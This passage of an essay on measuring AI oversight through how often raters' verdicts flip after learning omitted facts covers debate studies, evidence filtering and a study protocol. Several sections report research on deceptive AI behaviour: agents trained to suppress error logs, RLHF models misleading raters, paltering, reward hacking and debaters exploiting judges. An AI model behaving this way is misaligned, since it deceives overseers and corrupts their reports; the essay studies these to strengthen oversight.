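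The amount of disagreement among raters doesn't limit the flip rate. A fact that none of them knows causes no disagreement, but learning it could still change everyone's verdict.

### Mistakes that people recognise afterwards

Some disagreement disappears when people see a good explanation. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly. Their accuracy rises to 74% after discounting the clear mistakes they recognised once they saw the explanation. They recognised such mistakes in 9 of every 100 answers if discounting means counting those answers as right, or 12 if it means leaving them out. That is about a quarter or a third of their errors.

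These retractions resemble corrective flips, and the people who made them knew the subject well. But an explanation contains a whole argument, so it should change more minds than one omitted fact. It also came with the correct answer, and experts who have just learned that they were wrong may be quick to find a reason for the mistake.

People are worse at finding their own mistakes when the question is more open to interpretation. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how pairs of sentences were related and explained their labels. Later, they reviewed their own and each other's labels and explanations. They rejected 153 labels of "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second. In 92 of these cases (60%), the person who had given the label stood by it and only the others rejected it. Either that person was wrong and couldn't see it, or the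 others missed a legitimate reading. A study that counts only the times people reverse their own judgments would miss all 92 cases.

### Agreement without accuracy

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gives a good reason not to trust raters just because they agree. The paper studies A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, looked at both versions from 50 past tests and predicted the winner. Every test had a statistically significant result, and the original page had won exactly half of them.

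The 15 practitioners were right 48.5% of the time. Their most confident predictions did little better, at 49.3%, and their majority vote picked the winner in 24 of the 50 tests. Yet they agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dooskin thinks they shared folk wisdom about what makes a good web page, and that it didn't predict what visitors would do.

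Voting helps when raters make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. The correlation between the practitioners' choices was 0.54, so 15 of them carry about as much information as 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 1.8 independent people. Raters who were always right would also agree, but the practitioners' poor accuracy shows that they had mistakes in common.

Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so it benefits from the finding that experts do badly. With only 50 tests, the practitioners' true accuracy could be as high as about 58%. Their task was also unusually hard, and people rating an AI answer usually have more information. But AI judges had the same weakness. In one experiment, the company's AI judge voted repeatedly on each of 109 tests and gave a verdict only on the 33 where its votes were unanimous. An earlier run had also given verdicts on 31 of these 33, and all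 31 matched. Yet only 76% of the 33 verdicts were right, whereas always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 94% of the time.

The practitioners weren't shown how visitors had behaved, which would have settled each prediction. Any two practitioners gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time, assuming they chose each version about equally often. On average, raters can't disagree with themselves more than they disagree with each other, so these practitioners would probably have contradicted their own answers less than 25% of the time. But showing them the results would have contradicted 51.5% of their predictions.

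## How the verdict depends on who chooses the facts

Most facts are less decisive than A/B test results, and how much they should change a rater's judgment depends on how someone chose them.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the box has enough features to choose from, a buyer who treats each fact as if it had turned up by chance will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

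In a game-show puzzle from the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, the same fact supports different choices depending on the host's rule for revealing it. One of three rooms contains $100,000. You choose room 1, and the host opens room 2, which is empty. If he always opens an empty room that you didn't choose, you should switch to room 3, which has a two in three chance of containing the money. If he always opens room 2, whatever is in it, rooms 1 and 3 are equally likely to contain the money. If he opens a room only when you have chosen the one with the money, you should stay with room 1.

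### The same fact, found by chance or by searching

Suppose an AI answer could have any of ten problems, such as a missing warning or an outdated source. Each problem occurs in 10% of acceptable answers and 30% of unacceptable ones, independently of the others. A judge is 70% confident that the answer is acceptable.

If the judge checks for one randomly chosen problem and finds it, the likelihood ratio against the answer is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. The judge's confidence in the answer falls to 44%, and the verdict flips.

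Suppose a critic checks for all ten problems and mentions one if there are any. The critic will find something to mention in 65% of acceptable answers (1 − 0.9^10) and 97% of unacceptable ones (1 − 0.7^10). The likelihood ratio is only 0.97 ÷ 0.65 = 1.5. The judge's confidence should fall to 61%, so the verdict should stand.

The table shows what would happen over many such answers, 70% of them acceptable.

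| What the judge learns | Verdicts that flip | Final verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The result of one random check | 16% | 72% |
| One problem from the critic, which the judge treats as a chance find | 75% | 54% |
| One problem from the critic, and the judge allows for the search | 0% | 70% |
| The results of all ten checks | 23% | 84% |

Every problem the critic mentions is real, but the judge who ignores the search would be right more often without hearing from the critic. This judge's flip rate of 75% is also above 60%, the maximum for a calibrated judge with 70% confidence. The damage comes from the nine results the critic withholds, since a judge who saw all ten and rejected answers with three or more problems would be right 84% of the time.

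A judge who takes the search into account should become 97% confident when the critic finds nothing, because that is evidence too. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky similarly argues that the buyer's confidence should rise while the clever arguer is making points and drop sharply when he stops, because the buyer then knows no more are coming.

Partisan helpers are still worth listening to. The essay *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* argues that for many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case, so a convincing case is still some evidence. The ratio of 1.5 fits this, but it shrinks as the critic gets better at searching. With 50 possible problems instead of ten, the critic would find at least one in 99.5% of acceptable answers, and the judge would learn almost nothing from hearing about one.

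A fact that settles the question is no weaker because a critic chose it. If a certain problem never occurs in acceptable answers, the judge should reject any answer that has it, no matter how hard the critic searched to find it.

Raters will seldom know how many facts a helper looked at. Even a clear warning may not be enough, since the students who read one side of a legal dispute leaned towards that side despite knowing there was another. Requiring the critic to list every check, including those that found nothing, would probably help more.

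### How training can reward silence

An AI model that writes an answer also chooses which facts to include, and RLHF can train it to leave out the unwelcome ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes this with a mathematical model in which the AI system has complete information about what happened, while the rater sees only part of it. The rater guesses what the rest might be, averages the value of the possibilities, and gives feedback based on that average. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater, which may not be what is best.

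Their main example is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. A successful installation is worth 10 points and a failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is the extra harm of hiding it. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability s, and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values silence at −s(5 + r). Hiding a failure looks better than admitting it when:

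s < 5 ÷ (5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent gains from hiding failures unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means failure. Suppose the rater's suspicion is 20% and the installation succeeds half the time.

| Agent's behaviour | Value of a success | True value of a failure | Value of a failure to the rater | True average | Average to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 10 | −5 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
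| Hides errors | 10 | −6 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The agent that hides errors is worse but gets higher ratings, so training selects it. When Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on feedback from a simulated rater, the switch from hiding errors to showing them came at exactly the point the formula predicts.

The rater of the coffee answer has a similar problem. When an answer has no warning, either there is no risk or the answer has left the risk out. A rater who usually assumes there is no risk will prefer an answer that omits the warning to one that admits the risk.

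Making raters more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the agent shouldn't attempt it. An honest agent that doesn't try leaves the same log as one that tried, failed and hid the error. A very suspicious rater marks both down, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway, with any errors visible, to show that it has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. An AI model that adds unnecessary caveats and sources to its answers to reassure raters would be doing something similar.

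The problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI system behaves. A rater who knew that the agent always tries and always hides its failures would value silence at −6, so hiding them would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. In their model, the rater's suspicion stays the same while training changes the agent, much as the judge in the earlier example kept assuming that the critic had found its facts by chance.

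Developers could instead try to correct the training for what raters can't see. This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF led to the wrong one. But it requires knowing what raters believe when they see nothing, and sometimes even knowing that perfectly isn't enough to determine the right behaviour.

If the model is right, training favours omitting the facts that would have lowered an answer's rating, which are also the facts most likely to flip an approval once someone reveals them. A study that deletes random sentences from AI answers would therefore underestimate the flip rate for the omissions that training produces.

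### Wrong answers that people approve

A 2024 experiment found that training had this kind of effect on real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people up to three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or up to ten to judge a computer program. The researchers compared small AI models before and after RLHF, using outputs that were wrong both times. After RLHF, people approved 65.1% of the wrong answers about passages, up from 41.0%, and their approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had hardly become more accurate.

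The programming task resembles the installation example. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of. In the passage task, the trained models selected evidence that supported a wrong answer, but they also invented evidence, so omission doesn't explain the whole increase. The raters also had the passage containing the missing evidence, but little time to read it.

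Later work separates misleading but true statements, called paltering, from false ones. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues report that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful to users. Telling a model to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering. Their experiments in the imaginary shop suggest that RLHF mostly weakened the connection between what the model estimated to be true and what it told the customer, without making the model much more confused about the products.

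Asking raters to watch for paltering may not help much. When Liang and colleagues had people label several kinds of misleading language, including paltering, they agreed only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 out of 1. We would expect this if people can't recognise a misleading omission without knowing the omitted fact.

### Letting an opponent supply the missing fact

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides between them. Each side gains by mentioning whatever the other has left out. If one says that two cups of coffee a day may double the risk of cardiovascular death, the other can reply that this applies only to people with severe hypertension.

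In the example with ten possible problems, the critic has no reason to mention the checks that found nothing, but a defender of the answer does. If each side reports everything that helps it, the judge learns all ten results. A judge who had been taking the critic's facts at face value could then improve from 54% accuracy to 84%. This assumes both sides find all the facts and the judge weighs them correctly.

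Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and nobody contradicts it. They assign that answer without regard to whether it is true, so the system defends the correct answer about half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. They chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, they questioned a single copy instead. The main results come from 92 people who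 read debates and 80 who questioned a consultant.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used the same before-and-after design for claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources.

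The table gives all flips as a share of all verdicts. The figures for COVID-19 debates and consultancies are calculated from the counts and percentages that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Accuracy before → after | Corrective flips | Harmful flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
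| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% | 36.6% |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate in both studies, but it didn't make people more accurate. Someone who knew only the flip rates might have concluded that the consultants were more informative.

Debate overturned fewer correct verdicts than consultancy did, but it did not correct more wrong ones. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate overturned 11% of the verdicts that were right at first, while consultancy overturned 44%. In the COVID-19 study, the figures were 15% and 31%. Of the verdicts that were wrong at first, debate corrected 35% in the first study and 45% in the second, compared with 41% and 46% for consultancy. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting people from a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

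Consultancy also made people more confident. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly. Confidence rose less after debates, from 58% to 68%, although accuracy improved.

The first study is small, and its two groups started from different levels of accuracy. Participants could question the consultant but only read the debates, so the presence of an opponent was not the only difference. No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the flips are probably noise. But noise alone would not easily explain the debate result. Since 59% of the verdicts were wrong to begin with, about 59% of the flips would have been corrective if right and wrong verdicts had been equally likely to flip. The actual share was 19 of 23 (83%).

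In the COVID-19 study, verdicts also depended on which side the consultant argued for. When it supported the answer a participant had already given, 14% of verdicts flipped, compared with 60% when it supported the other answer. The 14% gives a rough idea of how often participants change their verdicts without being argued out of them, although some may have changed their minds because the consultant argued badly.

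People could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. A consultant who was right persuaded 75% of the participants who had been wrong, while a consultant who was wrong persuaded 51% of those who had been right. Because correct consultants persuaded people about 1.5 times as often as incorrect ones, being persuaded was weak evidence that the consultant was right, as in the example of the critic with ten checks.

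### When debate helps

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with one person. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

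With AI debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* attributes this partly to poor use of the text. Relative to the length of their speeches, the AI debaters quoted less than half as much of it as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. An opponent can supply an omitted fact only if it finds that fact and thinks to mention it. The AI debaters were 2023 models. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debates between stronger models did help judges who couldn't see the text.

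In a 2024 study, however, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no private information, AI judges didn't consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. Carro and colleagues also had mixed results with AI judges: GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. If so, debate may help with omitted facts, which are by definition new to the rater, but Carro and colleagues proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

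### Judges also respond to presentation

The main objection to debate is that judges may choose the side that argues better instead of the side that is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which changes in presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

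An effect of this size would matter in training, because debaters rewarded for winning can improve their presentation instead of their evidence. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Defenders of debate can reply that presentation helps whichever side uses it. If both debaters present their cases equally well, the advantage may largely cancel out, whereas a lone consultant has no opponent to offset it. Some evidence supports this. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what the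 score is meant to measure.

Liu and colleagues still see some hope for debate. They propose checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They also point out that they told the AI models how to argue, so their experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn to argue this way in training.

Another proposal is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues grouped individual verdicts in threes and took the majority vote. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting can remove the effect of presentation only if different things mislead different judges, which was not the case for the practitioners who predicted A/B tests.

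None of these remedies brings out a fact that each debater either lacks or has reason to omit. If two AI systems defend rival answers about coffee and both answers leave out the warning about severe hypertension, each system may also omit it from the debate to protect its own answer. Neither system can supply the user's blood pressure without first getting it from the user.

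## Whether flip rates could measure the quality of oversight

Developers who try debate, AI assistance or new instructions for raters need to know whether oversight has improved. The flip rate looks like a convenient measure, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. People can oversee an AI system well only if they have enough information about its answers.
2. When a verdict rests on enough information, one more fact will seldom flip it.
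3. A low flip rate is therefore a sign of good oversight.

If flip rates measured the quality of oversight, a company could show its raters one missing fact per answer, count how many judgments flip, and learn how good its oversight is without finding out which answers were acceptable.

### Where the argument fails

The first step is true, but information is only part of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. A rater who knows about severe hypertension but can't stop the coffee answer from reaching the user provides no oversight. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but the flip rate ignores severity. It counts a verdict that flips because coffee stains teeth the same as one that flips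 because coffee might double someone's risk of death.

The second step depends on what "enough" information means. If it means that no further fact would change the verdict, the step is true by definition, but nobody can check whether a rater has enough, because that depends on facts nobody has thought of. If it means as much information as a competent person could reasonably find, the step is false for close calls. A forecaster with excellent data may be only 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and seeing tomorrow's weather should then change the forecaster's verdict 40% of the time. Well-informed raters with hard questions may therefore flip more often than badly informed raters with easy ones.

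The third step reverses the second by inferring from a low flip rate that raters are well informed. Good information can lead to a low flip rate, but so can stubbornness, inattention or a failure to understand the fact. Suppose half of all panels of raters are well informed, and 90% of those have a flip rate below 10%. If 40% of the badly informed panels also have a flip rate below 10%, finding such a rate raises the chance that a panel is well informed from 50% to 69%. If 80% of them do, the chance rises only to 53%.

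A low flip rate can reflect a failure to revise answers that should change. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave AI models general rules about invented things, asked whether a conclusion followed, and then added facts one at a time. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of the irrelevant facts, but on another type, it correctly revised its answer after only 3.5% of the facts that should have overturned it.

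A verdict can also be just as stable when the evidence is missing. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with a medical image such as an X-ray or a heart tracing. They then replaced each image with a blank one and asked again. When they asked the model whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank. When they falsely claimed that three specialists preferred another answer, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%. Neither test showed that answers given without the image were clearly more likely to change. However, these challenges contained no true new facts, and the 94.4% rate in the second test left little room for a difference.

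A high flip rate is easier to interpret. If raters withdraw 30% of their approvals once they understand an omitted fact, while a comparison group withdraws 5%, many of the approvals depended on the raters not knowing that fact. The developer should treat those approvals as provisional, even if nobody can say whether the raters were right to withdraw them.

### Two panels with the same flip rate

Suppose two panels each judge 100 answers, learn one fact about each and judge them again. Both panels flip 20 verdicts.

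| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the fact | 70 | 70 |
| Corrective flips | 18 | 10 |
| Harmful flips | 2 | 10 |
| Right after the fact | 86 | 70 |

Accuracy rises by 16 points in Panel A and stays at 70% in Panel B. A stubborn Panel C with one flip of each kind would also stay at 70%, but its 2% flip rate would make it look like the best of the three.

Panel A uses new facts far better than the other panels, but its ordinary oversight is no better than theirs. In daily work, no researcher supplies the missing fact, so Panel A's 18 corrected verdicts would have stayed wrong, and each panel would have judged 70 answers correctly. A corrective flip shows that raters used the new information well, but also that they lacked information they needed, and the flip rate can't separate the two. A developer who wants to know how well oversight works now should look at accuracy before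 the fact is supplied, while one who is deciding whether to pay for better information should look at how much accuracy improves afterward.

The two panels' confidence matters as well. Suppose a panel gives 100 verdicts, of which 50 are guesses held with 50% confidence and 50 are held with 90% confidence. If 20 verdicts flip, the overall flip rate is 20% whichever ones they are. If 18 of the 20 are guesses, nothing is wrong. But if 18 are confident verdicts, the flip rate among the confident verdicts is 36%, well above the 20% that a calibrated panel could reach.

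### A protocol for measuring it

A usable study could work like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the answers that people actually oversee.
2. Fact-finders who never see the verdicts list true, relevant facts that each answer leaves out. Someone else verifies each fact and marks whether it counts for or against the answer.
3. A rater gives a verdict and the probability that the answer is acceptable for the person who asked.
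4. A computer randomly assigns the rater to receive one fact from the list, an irrelevant fact with the same introduction and length, or no fact.
5. The rater gives a verdict and a probability again.

The random sample matters because difficult answers inflate the flip rate. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, challenged the verdicts of nine AI models on items chosen because they were borderline. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the flip rates under scripted challenges were 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

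The list should include facts for and against the answer, and the computer should draw from it regardless of which side a fact supports. A fact in the answer's favour supports an approval and opposes a rejection, so researchers can work out afterwards which verdicts it supported. If every fact were a criticism, raters would soon expect one, and the calibrated limits on the flip rate would no longer apply.

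A one-sided set of facts or answers also distorts the balance between corrective and harmful flips. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the odds that an AI judge would flip were 1.54 times as high when its first verdict had been right. The paper attributes this largely to the design, because most of the added cues could flip only a right verdict. Felizzi and colleagues counted 99 harmful flips out of 100, but they had selected questions that the model initially got right, so there was almost nothing to correct.

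The group that receives no fact shows how often people change their judgments without new information, and the group that receives an irrelevant fact shows the effect of being interrupted and told something. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, used similar controls with an AI verifier that judged whether evidence supported an answer. They kept the evidence and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. A factual error in the explanation changed 34% to 55% of the verdicts, harmless rewording changed 1% to 4%, and repeating the same input changed 1.5%.

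The study also needs a few facts that settle the question, such as proof that a quoted dose is lethal, to catch raters who ignore new information. Another group could see the fact before giving any verdict, to show whether people in the main group kept their verdicts only because they had already given them.

The results should show corrective and harmful flips separately, broken down by confidence level and by approval or rejection. They should also include the noise-corrected rate and the full list of facts.

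### How many judgments it takes

To estimate a flip rate f to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, researchers need about this many independent judgments:

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) ÷ e²

Estimating a flip rate of 20% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 683 judgments (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03²). If 10% of the comparison group's verdicts change, estimating the difference between the groups to within three points takes about 1,068 judgments in each group, because both rates are uncertain.

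Flip rates are less precise for smaller categories. If 30% of the 683 first verdicts are wrong, only about 205 could flip from wrong to right. If half of those do, the margin of error on that 50% rate is about seven percentage points.

These numbers assume that every judgment comes from a different rater and concerns a different answer. Judgments of the same answer tend to flip together, so each adds less information. If k people judge each answer and their flips have a correlation of c, the required number grows by a factor of:

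1 + (k − 1) × c

Nobody has measured c for omitted facts, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much answers can differ. In its tests, GPT-4o-mini compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly, and flip rates ranged from 0% to 46% depending on the question. For twelve of those questions, the average is about 20% and the spread implies a correlation of about 0.2. With ten raters per answer, a study would then need about 1,912 judgments (683 × 2.8). If each rater also judged ten answers, and the correlation among one rater's flips was 0.1, the total would be about 2,527.

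In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgments by task when calculating the uncertainty of their results. Researchers who ignore that several judgments share a task will report margins of error that are too narrow.

### What it would cost

Raters are fairly cheap. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session they expected to last an hour. At that rate, if reading an answer and judging it twice takes five minutes, each pair of verdicts costs $1.25, and two groups of 1,068 pairs cost about $2,700.

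Finding the facts costs much more, since checking a single news answer could take the EBU's journalists several hours. Suppose a fact-finder needs two hours per answer and earns $40 an hour. If the two groups judge the same 1,068 answers, finding the facts costs about $85,000.

Having several raters judge each answer requires more judgments but saves money. With ten raters per answer in each group and a correlation of 0.2, the study needs about 5,980 judgments but only 299 answers. The raters cost about $7,500, and finding and verifying the facts costs about $24,000. These figures use invented wages, and doctors or lawyers would cost far more, but the facts would probably still be the main expense.

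### Facts that nobody supplies

Whoever writes the list decides which omissions the flip rate can detect. A company testing its own product has a reason to list harmless omissions, while a critic has a reason to list damaging ones. An independent group could write the list, or both sides could contribute facts to it, as long as the computer still chooses from it at random. Using an AI model to find facts would cut the cost, but if the same model wrote the answers, it might miss the same facts in both tasks.

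Two people who search separately for facts that would change a verdict can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one finds 30, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 30, or 40%. If the second person also found 40% of all such facts, there are about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 in total. Together the two found 38, so about 12 are missing. More are probably missing, because both people tend to find the obvious facts.

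This calculation can't account for facts that neither person could have found. Before anyone had studied coffee drinkers with severe hypertension, no list could have included the risk, and raters would have had no reason to flip. An AI agent that keeps an error out of its log creates the same problem if the fact-finders have only the log. The more information an AI system has that people lack, the more of the decisive facts the measurement may miss, so a low flip rate could be least informative for the systems that most need oversight.

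### What happens when the flip rate becomes a target

Raters who earn a bonus for a low flip rate can get it by never changing a verdict. A bonus for corrective flips could also be gamed, by getting the first verdict wrong on purpose. Paying for the accuracy of both verdicts removes these incentives, but it requires reference labels for at least some of the answers.

AI models could exploit the rate too. If a developer trains a model to write answers whose ratings seldom flip, the model could learn to include the important facts, as the developer wants. It could also learn to avoid definite claims, to add so many caveats that no fact is strictly missing, or to argue so persuasively that raters dismiss whatever they learn afterwards. If raters dismiss new facts, the flip rate would be very low even though oversight was very poor. It seems safer to use the rate for occasional audits, with new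 facts each time, and to keep it out of training.

### How it compares with other measures

When reference labels exist, the accuracy of the first verdicts is the most direct measure of oversight, but people who don't check anything can still score well on it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be right just as often with no oversight.

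They propose the agent score difference instead. The AI system argues for the true answer in one run and for a false one in another, and the judge says how likely each is to be right:

agent score difference = log(probability given to the true answer) − log(probability given to the false answer)

If the judge gives 80% to the true answer and 60% to the false one, the score is the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities, about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge gives both answers 100%, so the score is zero. The flip rate wouldn't detect this problem, because a judge who trusts the AI system no matter what they learn never flips.

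Recchia and colleagues likewise recommend comparing any oversight procedure with simply accepting the model's answer. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people used an AI model to answer factual questions, and found that those who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to be right. They suspect that some of the benefit reported in that experiment came from people simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

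Accuracy also doesn't show whether raters can tell good answers from bad ones or are merely strict. Suppose a new fact leads raters to reject 20% of the good answers and 20% of the bad answers they had approved. They have become stricter without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, as sensitivity (the ability to tell good from bad) and criterion (how much evidence a person requires before rejecting something).

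Chen and colleagues tested AI overseers that had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. The overseers could always see the review that exposed any error, while the researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its work. The overseers rejected 99.3% of the flawed recommendations when the model gave no account of its checking and 100% when the account was most detailed. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible overseer also rejected more of the correct recommendations, from 58% to 96%, so its verdicts changed often even though the restaurants and the evidence stayed the same.

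| Measure | What it shows | Needs reference labels? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first verdicts | How often oversight is right now | Yes | Blind trust in a good AI system scores well |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Yes | A rater who says 70% about every answer can be calibrated |
| Sensitivity and criterion | Whether raters are discerning or just strict | Yes | Doesn't show which facts they lack |
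| Agent score difference | Whether arguing for the truth persuades judges more | Yes | The AI system has to argue for false answers too |
| Martingale score | Whether starting beliefs predict later changes | No | People who ignore all evidence score perfectly |
| Flip rate | How far verdicts depend on supplied facts | Only to sort the flips | Stubborn people score well |

Shi and colleagues measure opportunity and risk by comparing human mistakes with a model's, which also requires labels. Labels are often hard to obtain. They looked for test questions whose labels were at least 90% accurate, considered more than 40 existing collections, and used eight, though they rejected some for other reasons, such as being too easy for AI models.

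### When there is no right answer to check

The flip rate adds the most when there are no labels, such as when people rate advice on a political dispute or a forecast that nobody can check yet. Agreement between raters, which developers often rely on in such cases, is a weak guide to whether a verdict is right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a committee's level of agreement separated right verdicts from wrong ones with a score of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

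Without labels, researchers can't tell whether verdicts improve after raters learn a verified fact, but they can see how often such facts change verdicts, which facts do so, and whether confident raters flip more often than they should. They can then add the influential facts to the rating task or ask for longer answers on those topics.

The Martingale score, which He and colleagues developed for AI models, uses the same before-and-after probabilities. Researchers fit a straight line to the data:

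change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

For a calibrated judge, M is zero. If M is positive, judges who start out surer tend to move further in the same direction. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions that He and colleagues tested. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on contested opinions, which have no right answer. At 0.103, someone who starts at 80% moves up about two percentage points more than someone who starts at 60%. The difference is small at each step but can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

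A study of human raters could report M alongside the flip rate at no extra cost. But random errors in the first probability lower M, because a rater who accidentally overstates their belief will probably report a lower figure next time. Careless answers could therefore hide a real tendency for raters to become more entrenched in their beliefs.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges would be cheap, and they would avoid a problem inherent in human studies, where a person who judges the same answer twice may remember the first verdict and defend it. Researchers can start an AI judge afresh for each verdict, so they can test the same answer with and without the fact as many times as they like.

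Researchers could get very different flip rates depending on which model they chose as the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that, on identical inputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The range was even wider when models faced counterarguments. In *Who Flips?* (2026), the steadiest model abandoned 17.5% of its initially right answers and the least steady abandoned 97.3%, while making the arguments longer or shorter changed any one model's rate by at most 10.5 points.

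In the Meta study, the flip rate also depended on the rating scale. A mild expression of doubt immediately flipped 14% of verdicts when the judges had two options and 0.5% when they used a five-point scale, on which a flip generally required a move of two or more points. Across all the scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of flips were harmful, compared with 52% and 53% in the two human experiments on consultancy. These shares are fairly close, but the tasks were different, and the share also depends on how many verdicts were right to begin with.

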